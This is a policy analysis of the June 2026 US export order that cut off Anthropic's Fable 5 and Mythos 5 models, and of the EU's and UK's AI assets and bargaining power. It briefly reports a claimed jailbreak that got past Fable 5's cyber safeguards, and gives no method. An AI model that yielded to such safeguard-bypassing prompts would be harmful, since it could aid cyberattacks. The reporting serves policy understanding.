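# Europe's AI assets and its weak bargaining position, compared with the United Kingdom's

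## What a strategic position in AI is, and the June 2026 shutdown

The European Union (EU) has several things that the artificial intelligence (AI) industry needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the EU's member states together form one of the world's largest markets for AI products. But European companies and public bodies rely on American developers for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The United Kingdom (UK), which left the EU in 2020 and is not counted as part of "Europe" here, also relies on American developers, but its government employs specialists who test advanced models. In June 2026, neither the EU's assets nor the UK's expertise prevented the US government from cutting off access to two American models at a few hours' notice.

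On 9 June Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair software flaws before attackers could use them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

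### The order and the reasons for it

Only Anthropic had any warning, and it had very little. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June about a report in which its researchers had bypassed the new model's safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that a call at 1 p.m. Washington time set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost Fable at about 10 p.m., or 4 a.m. on Saturday in Brussels.

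Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security noted. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Lutnick cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

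The legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two new steps. The department treated a model itself as a controlled item, where earlier rules had dealt with its code or its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and it treated remote use of the model as an export. The department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had placed remote use of cloud software outside export control. The department also used a power tied to a short list of countries as the basis for a ban on every foreigner in the world. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the technology inside the model. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough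 of those answers, a technique called distillation, but the essay finds that the existing rules fit this argument poorly.

On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the order's legal and factual grounds in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published, and on 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued. Neither step could help users abroad that week, because the order took effect at once and could be contested only through American institutions. The idea that remote use can require American permission has since spread. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips and servers, including those in third countries, though the rule does not cover models.

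Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave one publicly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He said that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Its later tests found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists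 argued much the same in an open letter described in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. On either account, the decision involved American companies and officials, and no European government had a part in it.

The end of the controls followed the same pattern. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, all of them American, to use Mythos 5 again (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Four days later he removed the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced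 AI models*, 2026). Europeans regained access to Fable 5 on terms they had not negotiated and Washington could revoke.

### How Europe and the UK reacted

The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded at first with appeals. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*, 2026). Neither official threatened consequences if the United States refused. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, came closer to a threat on 17 June, when he warned that "we won't buy any models" from companies whose products could be switched off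 overnight (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026).

Some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to shut off access as a "kill switch". Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight. Many of the calls for Europe to speed up work on its own models centred on Mistral, a French company and the EU's most credible AI developer. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models) with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order came within days.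 By 25 June Brussels had opened talks with the White House about regaining access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

The UK had a stronger case because its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had helped to probe Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Even so, Downing Street spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

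Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, objected to the talk of a kill switch. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argued that the administration had first asked for a voluntary withdrawal covering all users, including Americans, and that export control was merely the strongest tool immediately available. Export control by its nature applies to foreigners. The alternatives were slower or a worse fit. Sanctions law would have required the president to declare an emergency with a foreign source, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to recalling a product. Christakis still thought nationality was a poor test of danger, since the order locked out a French specialist defending a hospital network but not an American criminal.

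This argument is convincing for 12 June. It fits 26 June less well, because by then Washington was deciding who should get Mythos 5 back first, and it approved only American organisations. The argument is also uncomfortable for Europe, because if the administration was not thinking about Europe at all, nothing Europe owns influenced the decision.

### Asset, leverage and position

Much of the debate since June conflates assets, leverage and a strong position. An asset is something a country has that AI developers or other states need or want. Leverage is the ability to change another state's or company's decision because it would lose something by refusing. A strong position is broader and more lasting, and consists of secure access to frontier models, a say in the rules for them, and the ability to withstand pressure.

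ASML is a major asset for the Netherlands but doesn't give it much leverage. It is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which every leading-edge chip depends on. Yet when Dylan, a former policy lead at AISI, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations over ASML's sales to China, none of the Americans cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for restraint. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* attributes this partly to ASML's reliance on American technology, including a light source from San Diego. A more recent case also suggests that Dutch leverage is limited. In response to a bill in Congress that would tighten export controls further, the Dutch government sent a trade delegation to lobby against it (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*).

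Leverage, in turn, need not amount to a strong position, because a host country might win a concession in a negotiation and still lose access in an emergency. The French AI and Digital Council, in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), accepted that hosting data centres might help France in negotiations with the US authorities but thought that it would not prevent a cut-off. The June order shows why, since it bound Anthropic as an American company, wherever the computers running its models were.

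By these standards the EU's position in June was weak on access and on rules, but it could withstand the loss better than the rhetoric suggested. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, expected the short-run economic damage to be modest, with cyber-defence the main exception. GPT-5.5 remained on sale, downloadable models were only months behind, and European administrations had not yet built American AI deeply into their work. Shamir also expected Washington to restore access, which it did eleven days later. However, in late June OpenAI restricted its next models, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the US government's request, so a second American supplier would still leave Europe exposed to decisions made in Washington. Europe will also become more vulnerable to a loss of access as its hospitals, banks and ministries use these systems more.

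ASML's machines are the standard example of a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot soon replace. A country that threatens to cut off supply at a chokepoint has to expect retaliation. Vertical escalation stays within the same supply chain. For example, the US could withhold American components or apply its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. Horizontal escalation moves the dispute to another field, such as tariffs, finance or defence. One of Dylan's three conditions for leverage is the ability to withstand both kinds of escalation, at least for a time.

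### Middle powers and the choices before them

Commentators usually class the EU and the UK as middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that international-relations scholars have never agreed on what the term means. Some go by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international institutions or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI often mean the most advanced economies other than the United States and China. The paper instead defines a middle power by its position, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, regional influence or regulatory activity that gives it some leverage over how others' models are used. It sets the frontier at 10^26 computing operations in training, the threshold in a Californian law, and judges from third-party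 estimates that both Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below it.

A middle power here means any country or bloc that cannot match the United States or China in AI but has enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect how AI develops or on what terms others can use it. The gap in compute alone is wide. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5%, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China, in a research note cited by DW. A Chatham House paper on sovereign AI, meaning a state's ability to shape and use AI in its own interest, concluded that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient, but that middle powers can still obtain some control and leverage.

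There are four views on how to obtain them. Some would trade, offering American companies data-centre sites, electricity and industrial capacity in return for guaranteed access to their best models. Others would threaten to withhold what the Americans cannot replace, chiefly chip-making equipment. A third group would build European or allied models, so that a cut-off would matter less, and a fourth would regulate, using the EU's market and its AI law to bind the companies that sell there. The four approaches can be combined, and Shamir recommends elements of several, but they compete for money and political attention and rest on different assumptions. Their advocates disagree about whether control of a hard-to-replace input gives leverage over a state that can retaliate elsewhere, and whether the EU can act as one when export licensing remains a national power. They also disagree about whether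 middle powers will bargain together when each can seek its own exemption from Washington, as the UK did in June.

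## What the EU and the UK each have

The EU has more physical, commercial and legal assets in AI than the UK. The UK has AISI's specialists and the stronger research laboratory, although an American company owns it. Both depend on American-designed chips and cloud services that American companies dominate.

The fullest recent inventory of what the EU has is *Study on the EU's critical digital capacities deployment beyond 2027* (Izsak, Simmonds and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission paid the consultancy Technopolis Group to produce and which covers a range of digital technologies. The researchers questioned experts in successive rounds and surveyed 380 companies by telephone. They then rated how far the EU depends on other countries, and how far those countries depend on it, in eight categories such as raw materials, components and skilled staff. AI was among the fields where the EU was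 most dependent. Its dependence was high in seven of the eight categories, and other countries' dependence on the EU was high in none. In microelectronics, other countries depended heavily on the EU in two categories. The ratings are judgements, and the tables contain slips (the printed total for AI is six, although seven cells read "High"), so the broad pattern is safer to use than the scores.

Many published figures for "Europe" also include the UK and Norway, and so overstate what the EU itself has.

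| Layer | EU | UK | Who could withhold it? | Could it move abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | ASML: every extreme ultraviolet machine and about 83% of all lithography | Specialist suppliers, no equivalent of ASML | The Dutch government, through export licences | Only slowly |
| Chips | About 10% of the world market, with few advanced AI chips | Arm and smaller design firms | National governments, through export licences | Factories slowly, design firms easily |
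| Compute in operation | About 5% of the world total | Isambard-AI (5,448 Nvidia chips) and commercial sites | The owners, many of them American; governments for public machines | Installed chips rarely, new investment easily |
| Electricity | Low-carbon surpluses in France and the Nordic countries; prices two to three times American levels | Very high prices and a long connection queue | Governments and grid operators, by refusing connections | No, but data centres can go elsewhere |
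| Cloud services | European providers hold 15% of the regional market | Amazon and Microsoft hold 30–40% each | Mostly American companies | Yes |
| Models | Mistral | Google DeepMind, owned by Google | The companies; Washington too, for Google's models | Yes, by sale or by moving staff |
| Industry | About 15% of GDP | About 9% of GDP | Companies; governments for licensed goods | Partly, by sale or new investment |
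| Industrial data | Large but scattered among firms | Strongest in public health records | The firms or public bodies that hold it | Yes, by copying |
| Capital | €109 billion of venture capital in digital technology, 2015–2025 | £500 million Sovereign AI Fund and a large private market | Investors; governments for public money | Yes |
| Market size | About 450 million people | About 69 million people | EU institutions; the UK government and Parliament | No |
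| Legal powers | A binding AI law | Takeover screening, but no general AI law | The Commission; UK ministers | No |
| Research talent | Strong universities and institutes | Strong universities and company laboratories | Nobody, in practice | Yes |
| State technical staff | AI Office: more than 125 staff of all kinds (2025) | AISI: more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (2025) | The Commission; UK ministers | Yes, mainly to companies |

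### Chip-making equipment and chips

ASML's market share depends on what is counted. It has 100% of the market for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. For all lithography, including the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that Canon and Nikon also make, Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts its share at about 83%. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* gives 79% of "global lithography" without saying whether that means revenue or machines. Those two shares can differ widely because an EUV machine costs more than $100 million. An older estimate in eeNews Analog's *ASML increases dominance of lithography market* gave ASML 85.4% of revenue but 60% of units. A figure of 94% also circulates, but it is too low for EUV and higher than any of these estimates for the whole market, so it means little without an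 explanation of what it counts.

ASML sold 300 new lithography systems in 2025, including 48 EUV machines by Tom's Hardware's count. A quarter of its €32.7 billion in sales came from servicing and upgrading machines customers already had, so a government could withhold maintenance as well as new machines. The Dutch government, which licenses the exports, makes that decision, although American rules also apply to the machines.

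ASML is wary of more political control. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, criticised the semiconductor controls in the EU's revised Chips Act, according to *ASML's warning for Europe* (Blackman, 2026). Fouquet believes no region controls enough of the AI supply chain to direct outcomes by deciding who gets chips.

Moving ASML would take years, since its staff and suppliers are concentrated around Veldhoven in the southern Netherlands, and its optics come from Zeiss in Germany. It could more easily make new investments elsewhere. In 2024 the Dutch government committed about €2.5 billion to housing, transport, training and the power grid in the region to reduce that risk.

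A competitor could also make ASML a less valuable asset, even if nothing relocates. According to The Science Talk's *Europe's AI Value Chain Position* (2026), a Chinese consortium that includes Huawei was reported in July to have begun making its own DUV machines, with five due for delivery this year. ASML's shares fell about 6% on the news. Five is a small number, and the machines don't compete with EUV, but DUV machines still print most of the layers on every advanced chip.

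The EU is much weaker in chips themselves. IO+'s *Europe has 10% of the chip market* gives Europe's share in its title, and Izsak and colleagues warn that the EU's share of production could be only about 8% in 2030 without major new capacity. European firms, notably Germany's Infineon and the Franco-Italian STMicroelectronics, are strong in chips for power management, cars and sensors. The EU relies on American designers and Asian factories for the advanced processors and memory that AI needs. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a €30 billion factory for chips of 3 nanometres and below, according to H/Advisors (2026), a public-affairs firm.

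The UK's strength is in chip design. Arm, based in Cambridge, licenses processor designs used in nearly every smartphone and a growing number of data-centre chips, including Nvidia's Grace processor. The UK government can block the export of some of these designs. In 2022 Arm concluded that neither the UK nor the US government would approve the sale of its most advanced server designs to the Chinese company Alibaba.

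But design firms change hands easily. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and still owns about nine-tenths of it. Arm's shares trade in New York, and many of its engineers work in the United States and India. SoftBank also bought Graphcore, a Bristol designer of AI chips, in 2024, and the American firm Qualcomm bought London-based Alphawave the following year. In each case the engineers could stay in the UK, but owners abroad gained control over what to build and whom to supply.

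### Compute

Other estimates of Europe's share of AI compute are close to the ifo Institute's figure of under 5%, but they cover different areas. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones*, citing Epoch AI research, gives about 5% for the EU alone. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, gives roughly 5% for Europe including the UK and Norway, down from 6–7% in early 2025. If both figures are about right, the EU's own share is probably a little under 5%.

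RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* estimates that at the start of 2026 Europe had computing capacity equivalent to about 123,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, while the United States had the equivalent of roughly 1.4 million. Europe's capacity is also spread across many clusters, most of them too small to train a frontier model. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?* argues that even a 4.8% share would allow work close to the frontier if it were concentrated in a few facilities. On its reading of Epoch AI's list, France is the only European country due to host one of the world's twenty largest data centres.

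Europe 2031 forecasts that AI compute across the continent will rise from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, with France hosting 37% of it. Because other regions are also building, it expects Europe's global share to peak at 8% in 2028 and fall to just above 5% by 2031. The forecast assumes that companies complete most of what they have announced. A few cancellations would matter a great deal, because the ten largest of the 101 known projects that AI World tracks account for more than half of the planned capacity.

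A government can tax or regulate a data centre on its soil, and might seize one in an emergency, but the owner normally decides who uses the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Governments have more control over public machines such as JUPITER in Germany, the EU's first exascale supercomputer (able to perform a billion billion calculations a second), and Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol.

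Isambard-AI is the UK's most powerful public AI computer. It cost £225 million, entered full service in July 2025 and has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. The EU's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 chips of the same type. Isambard-AI is valuable for research, and ministers can decide who gets time on it, but it is far too small to train a model that could compete with the best American ones.

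Both machines depend on Nvidia, an American supplier. Izsak and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia takes around 80% of all revenue from AI data-centre chips, and they list six EU-funded supercomputers built around its processors. The US government has already shown that it can ration these chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting chip exports to 17 EU member states, while exempting the UK and the other ten member states. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that spring before it took effect.

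### Electricity and the UK's grid

Plentiful electricity is an asset, but its supply varies greatly within the EU. France exported a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, largely thanks to its nuclear plants, and Europe 2031 also identifies Nordic hydropower and Iberian solar as good bases for data centres. Old industrial sites in Germany and Poland are attractive because some already have grid connections of a gigawatt or more. But grid congestion has held back new data centres in Dublin and Amsterdam for years. Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the Commission on competitiveness found that EU companies paid two to three times the American price for electricity. The Commission's package of June 2026 still aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to H/Advisors.

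The UK's target is also steep. The government's Compute Roadmap of July 2025 estimated that the UK would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data-centre capacity by 2030. That is three times what Europe 2031 expects for the whole continent at the end of 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Roadmap counts all AI-capable capacity while Europe 2031 counts known AI data centres.

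The grid is the main obstacle. In early 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, said that about 140 proposed data centres were seeking some 50 gigawatts of connections, more than Great Britain's peak demand of about 45 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but speculative applications still take up places in the queue. Serious developers can wait many years for a connection, while a data centre takes perhaps two years to build.

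Electricity is also expensive in Britain. In 2023 British industrial users paid more for it than those in any other member of the International Energy Agency, and about four times as much as American ones. Gas-fired plants often set the wholesale price, and network charges and levies add to the bill. Scotland often has more wind power than the grid can carry south, but the government decided in 2025 to keep a single national wholesale price, so a data centre beside a Scottish wind farm doesn't automatically get cheaper power. Ministers have instead designated AI Growth Zones, where they promise developers faster connections and, in some regions, a discount on their electricity bills.

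Governments and grid operators could withhold electricity by refusing to connect new sites. Cutting off a site already in use would be much harder, and a company refused in one country can build in another.

### Cloud services

European providers held 15% of their home market for cloud services in 2024, down from 29% in 2017, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their revenues more than tripled in that time, but the market grew sixfold to €61 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70%, while the leading European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each. Some writers give the three American companies' share as 85%, but that is the share of all non-European providers, including smaller ones.

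In July 2025 the UK's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud services. As in the EU, then, the power to withhold cloud services lies mostly in the United States.

### Models: Mistral and DeepMind

Only one of the world's 64 top large language models is European, as Soumaya Keynes noted in *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026). Wider counts vary with the year and with how notable a model must be to qualify. *AI power play* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) lists 40 foundation models for the United States, 15 for China and three for all of Europe, while The Science Talk lists 61 American and 25 European ones. These totals don't measure how much of Google's work takes place in London.

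Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, and ASML became its largest shareholder. OpenAI was close to a valuation of $500 billion at about the same time, according to ECFR. In the view of RCR Wireless (2025), the ASML partnership strengthened Europe in parts of the AI supply chain, but competing on scale was unrealistic. Mistral trains on American chips. The French government could use its foreign-investment law to block a sale of the company, but neither the government nor Mistral can recall the models Mistral has already released for download.

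DeepMind would have given the UK a much stronger claim if it had stayed British-owned. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. British ministers had little power to stop the sale. They could generally intervene on national-security grounds only if the target's turnover exceeded £70 million or the merger created or increased a share of supply of at least 25%, and DeepMind was a research company with almost no sales. Its founders later sought more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its American research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

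Google DeepMind is still based in London under Demis Hassabis, and its staff, salaries and former employees benefit the British economy. But Google's management in California decides which models to release and to whom. An American export order like the one in June could cover a model developed in London, and the British government has no comparable power over Google's models.

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, buyers of AI companies must notify the government of many deals, whatever the target's turnover, and ministers can block them. In November 2022 ministers used the Act to order the Chinese-owned firm Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport. They could also use it to block a future sale like DeepMind's in 2014, but not to reverse that sale or stop a founder from moving to California.

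### Industry and industrial data

Manufacturing makes up about 15% of GDP in the EU, roughly 10% in the United States and 9% in the UK. ECFR argues that this matters for AI because many of its benefits will depend on manufactured goods, such as AI-designed drugs or self-driving vehicles. The EU sells more goods to the United States, chiefly cars, machines and chemicals, than it buys from it. Some firms already profit from the AI boom, and Dutch machinery output in September 2026 was 43% higher than a year earlier, helped by ASML, according to The Straits Times.

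Izsak and colleagues list industrial robots, car chips, advanced optics and high-purity chemicals among things other countries need from Europe. Ownership weakens Europe's leverage over robots. Of the three robot makers they name, ABB and Stäubli are Swiss, and the Chinese company Midea has controlled Germany's KUKA since 2017. ABB agreed in October 2025 to sell its robotics business to SoftBank. Robot factories may stay in Europe after such sales, but with the owners elsewhere, a European government would have to use export licensing or emergency powers to restrict supply.

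The same factories produce data on how machines run, wear out and fail. ECFR sees this as an underused asset, along with health, energy and financial data, and points to the EU's Data Act, which requires companies to share some of what they hold. But Izsak and colleagues found that data sits in separate stores with inconsistent rules, and that companies are growing more reluctant to share it as they realise what it is worth. No European authority could offer or withhold this data as a single package. Once a company has given a copy of its data to an AI developer abroad, nobody can reliably take it back.

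The UK has less industrial data than the EU, but it has an unusual public asset in its National Health Service records, which cover almost the whole population. Public bodies set the terms on which researchers and companies may use these records.

### Capital, market size and legal powers

Digital technology companies in the EU attracted €109 billion in venture capital between 2015 and 2025, far less than American ones, according to Izsak and colleagues. The EU's leading companies spent €19.2 billion on software research and development in 2023, compared with €143.6 billion for leading American companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than the EU group combined. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, is somewhat more hopeful about a Europe that includes the UK, because venture capital investment in start-ups there nearly quadrupled over the decade.

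The UK's Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million to support British AI companies, which is useful for young firms but only about a third of what Mistral raised in a single round. Governments can withhold only the public share of AI investment, and private investors can move their money wherever they like.

The EU has a large market that can't move abroad, with about 450 million people and an economy of some €18 trillion, about five times the size of the UK's. Its public sector is also a major customer. H/Advisors reports that the Commission wants to redirect €264 billion of annual public spending on information technology, with a preference for open-source products and checks on foreign control. National and local authorities control most of that spending, so the Commission could not withhold it alone.

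The EU also has legal powers over AI that the UK lacks. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine the companies that make them. UK regulators instead apply existing rules on competition, data and product safety, and AISI tests models by agreement with the developers.

### Researchers and state experts

The evidence on talent is mixed. Experts in the Technopolis study rated the EU's skills as high in most digital fields but only medium in AI, and Izsak and colleagues also list the loss of skilled people to the United States among the EU's weaknesses. The Centre for European Reform finds that more tech workers now move from the United States to Europe than in the other direction, though it counts the UK as part of Europe. Both findings can be true if the people who leave are the ones AI laboratories want most. The UK has leading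 universities, Google DeepMind, and research offices of OpenAI and Anthropic in London. Neither the EU nor the UK could order its researchers to stop working for American companies, and most of those researchers could move abroad within months.

Far fewer experts work for governments. In 2025, AISI, which the UK set up in November 2023, reported more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, reported more than 125 staff that year, but that total includes lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as engineers. UK ministers could withhold AISI's services by telling it to stop testing a company's models or sharing its findings. Keeping its staff would be harder, because AI companies recruit the same people and can pay them several times as much.

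## Trading data-centre sites and industrial capacity for access to American models

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has done the most to work out how Europe could trade its assets for access. He wants middle powers to host data centres for American AI companies and offer factories that can turn what the models design into products. In exchange, they would get guaranteed use of the best models. Europe 2031, a scenario published in June 2026, days before the Fable order, recommends a similar bargain over data centres. In the scenario, Europe falls steadily behind, and in 2029 Washington rations AI compute and halves Europe's allocation. RAND, in a submission to the Commission, likewise advised the EU to pursue "strategic indispensability" instead of trying to own every layer of the AI supply chain.

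### Why American companies might need Europe

The bargain is worthwhile only if frontier models become a basic input to the economy, which Leicht thinks may well happen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, he worried that a country with a dependable lead of perhaps twelve months could use its better models to speed up research, software and AI development itself, leaving everyone else further behind. Forethought, a research organisation, also treats frontier access as the biggest lever middle powers have, and wants them to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies.

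Frederike Kaltheuner, who advises the AI Now Institute, is unconvinced. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Kaltheuner points out that better models enrich Europe only if the extra output is worth more than the extra price, and that the companies that own the models set the price. Nobody has yet established whether the extra output is worth the price for a whole economy, and the June shutdown was too short and too narrow to show it.

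American companies also need places to build data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites an estimate that AI data centres will probably draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity and has been slow to add more. Many developers burn gas on site to avoid the queue for a grid connection, but GE Vernova, one of the largest gas turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres. The Gulf states offer money and fast permits, but Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in March 2026.

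The American shortage is still mostly a forecast, though. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American project takes 24 months from approval to running chips. Of the other nine countries they studied, only the UAE is faster, at 22 months. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth in their ranking of returns, behind the UAE, Finland (the only EU member of the four), Canada and India.

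The last step in the argument is that, with mutual dependence, a cut-off would hurt the Americans too. Maximilian Negele, a co-author of Europe 2031, told Jahangir (*Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, 2026) that hosted compute would be a strong bargaining chip because a government with physical access could in theory shut it down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this with the power of oil producers in OPEC. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could provide enough leverage, provided the host could credibly take it offline.

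By their figures, a 100-megawatt centre with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month, so a gigawatt might earn close to $2 billion. An operator would be reluctant to lose that income, but a government that closed the site would also hurt the local firms that used it. The leverage from a single deal would also shrink quickly. One gigawatt was about 3% of the world's roughly 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the start of 2026, but it would be less than 0.3% of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031.

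This is why the scenario sets such a high target, with 15% of the world's AI compute on European soil by 2031, counting the UK and Norway. Kaltheuner calculates that this would take 55 gigawatts, compared with about 2 today. Running constantly, that capacity would use around 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than all of Germany used in 2024. The scenario projects that most of Europe's extra share would come at the expense of the United States, because chip makers are already producing close to their limit and can't supply both. Daan Juijn, another co-author, told Science|Business that European companies would ideally own all of these data centres, but the group thinks Europe is too far behind to wait for them.

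### How a compute-for-access deal would work

In the version Leicht described to 80,000 Hours, the host makes it possible to build about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within one to two years, ideally at the American companies' expense. In return, the developer promises in writing that customers in the host's market will get the same models as customers in the United States. Leicht calls this "access parity". For example, if Anthropic sold Fable 5 in the United States, it would also have to sell it in any country or bloc that had given it a data centre.

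Access parity covers ordinary commercial sales. It would not admit a British bank or a German utility to a restricted programme such as Project Glasswing, or give a government the model versions that American agencies use. Leicht thinks the host country would also have to agree security standards with Washington to get either, which would probably include scrutiny of each company's links to China.

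Europe's main difficulty is speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical wait at 34 months in the UK and 42 in Germany, excluding early land permits. The Centre for Future Generations, in a submission proposing fast-track compute zones, says permitting in the EU often takes more than 48 months. Leicht's benchmark is demanding even by American standards. The large data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had nearly 500 megawatts running within eighteen months, about half of what he would like a host to offer in roughly the same time. France comes closest in the EU, because it has already cleared the land permits for twelve sites and has found four more beside power stations, where a connection could be almost immediate.

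Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value over twelve years. On that basis, the UK's ten extra months would cost nearly half a billion dollars. They conclude that governments should shorten the queue and not spend public money on cheap electricity for a profitable industry. This advice is sensible where power prices are moderate, but it suits the UK less well. In their model, doubling the American electricity price costs $441 million. At the British industrial price of 2023, about four times the American one, a data centre would lose about $1.3 billion, more than from a two-year delay. The discounts in Britain's AI Growth Zones therefore matter to any British offer, although the promise of grid connections up to five years earlier may still be worth more to a developer.

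Leicht wants hosts to sign deals with companies because Washington can reopen its own deals over unrelated issues. His example is the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, which included data centres. That December the American side brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI later backed away from its British data-centre project, Stargate UK, citing copyright rules and energy prices. OpenAI's withdrawal also counts against Leicht's proposal, since it shows that companies can back out too.

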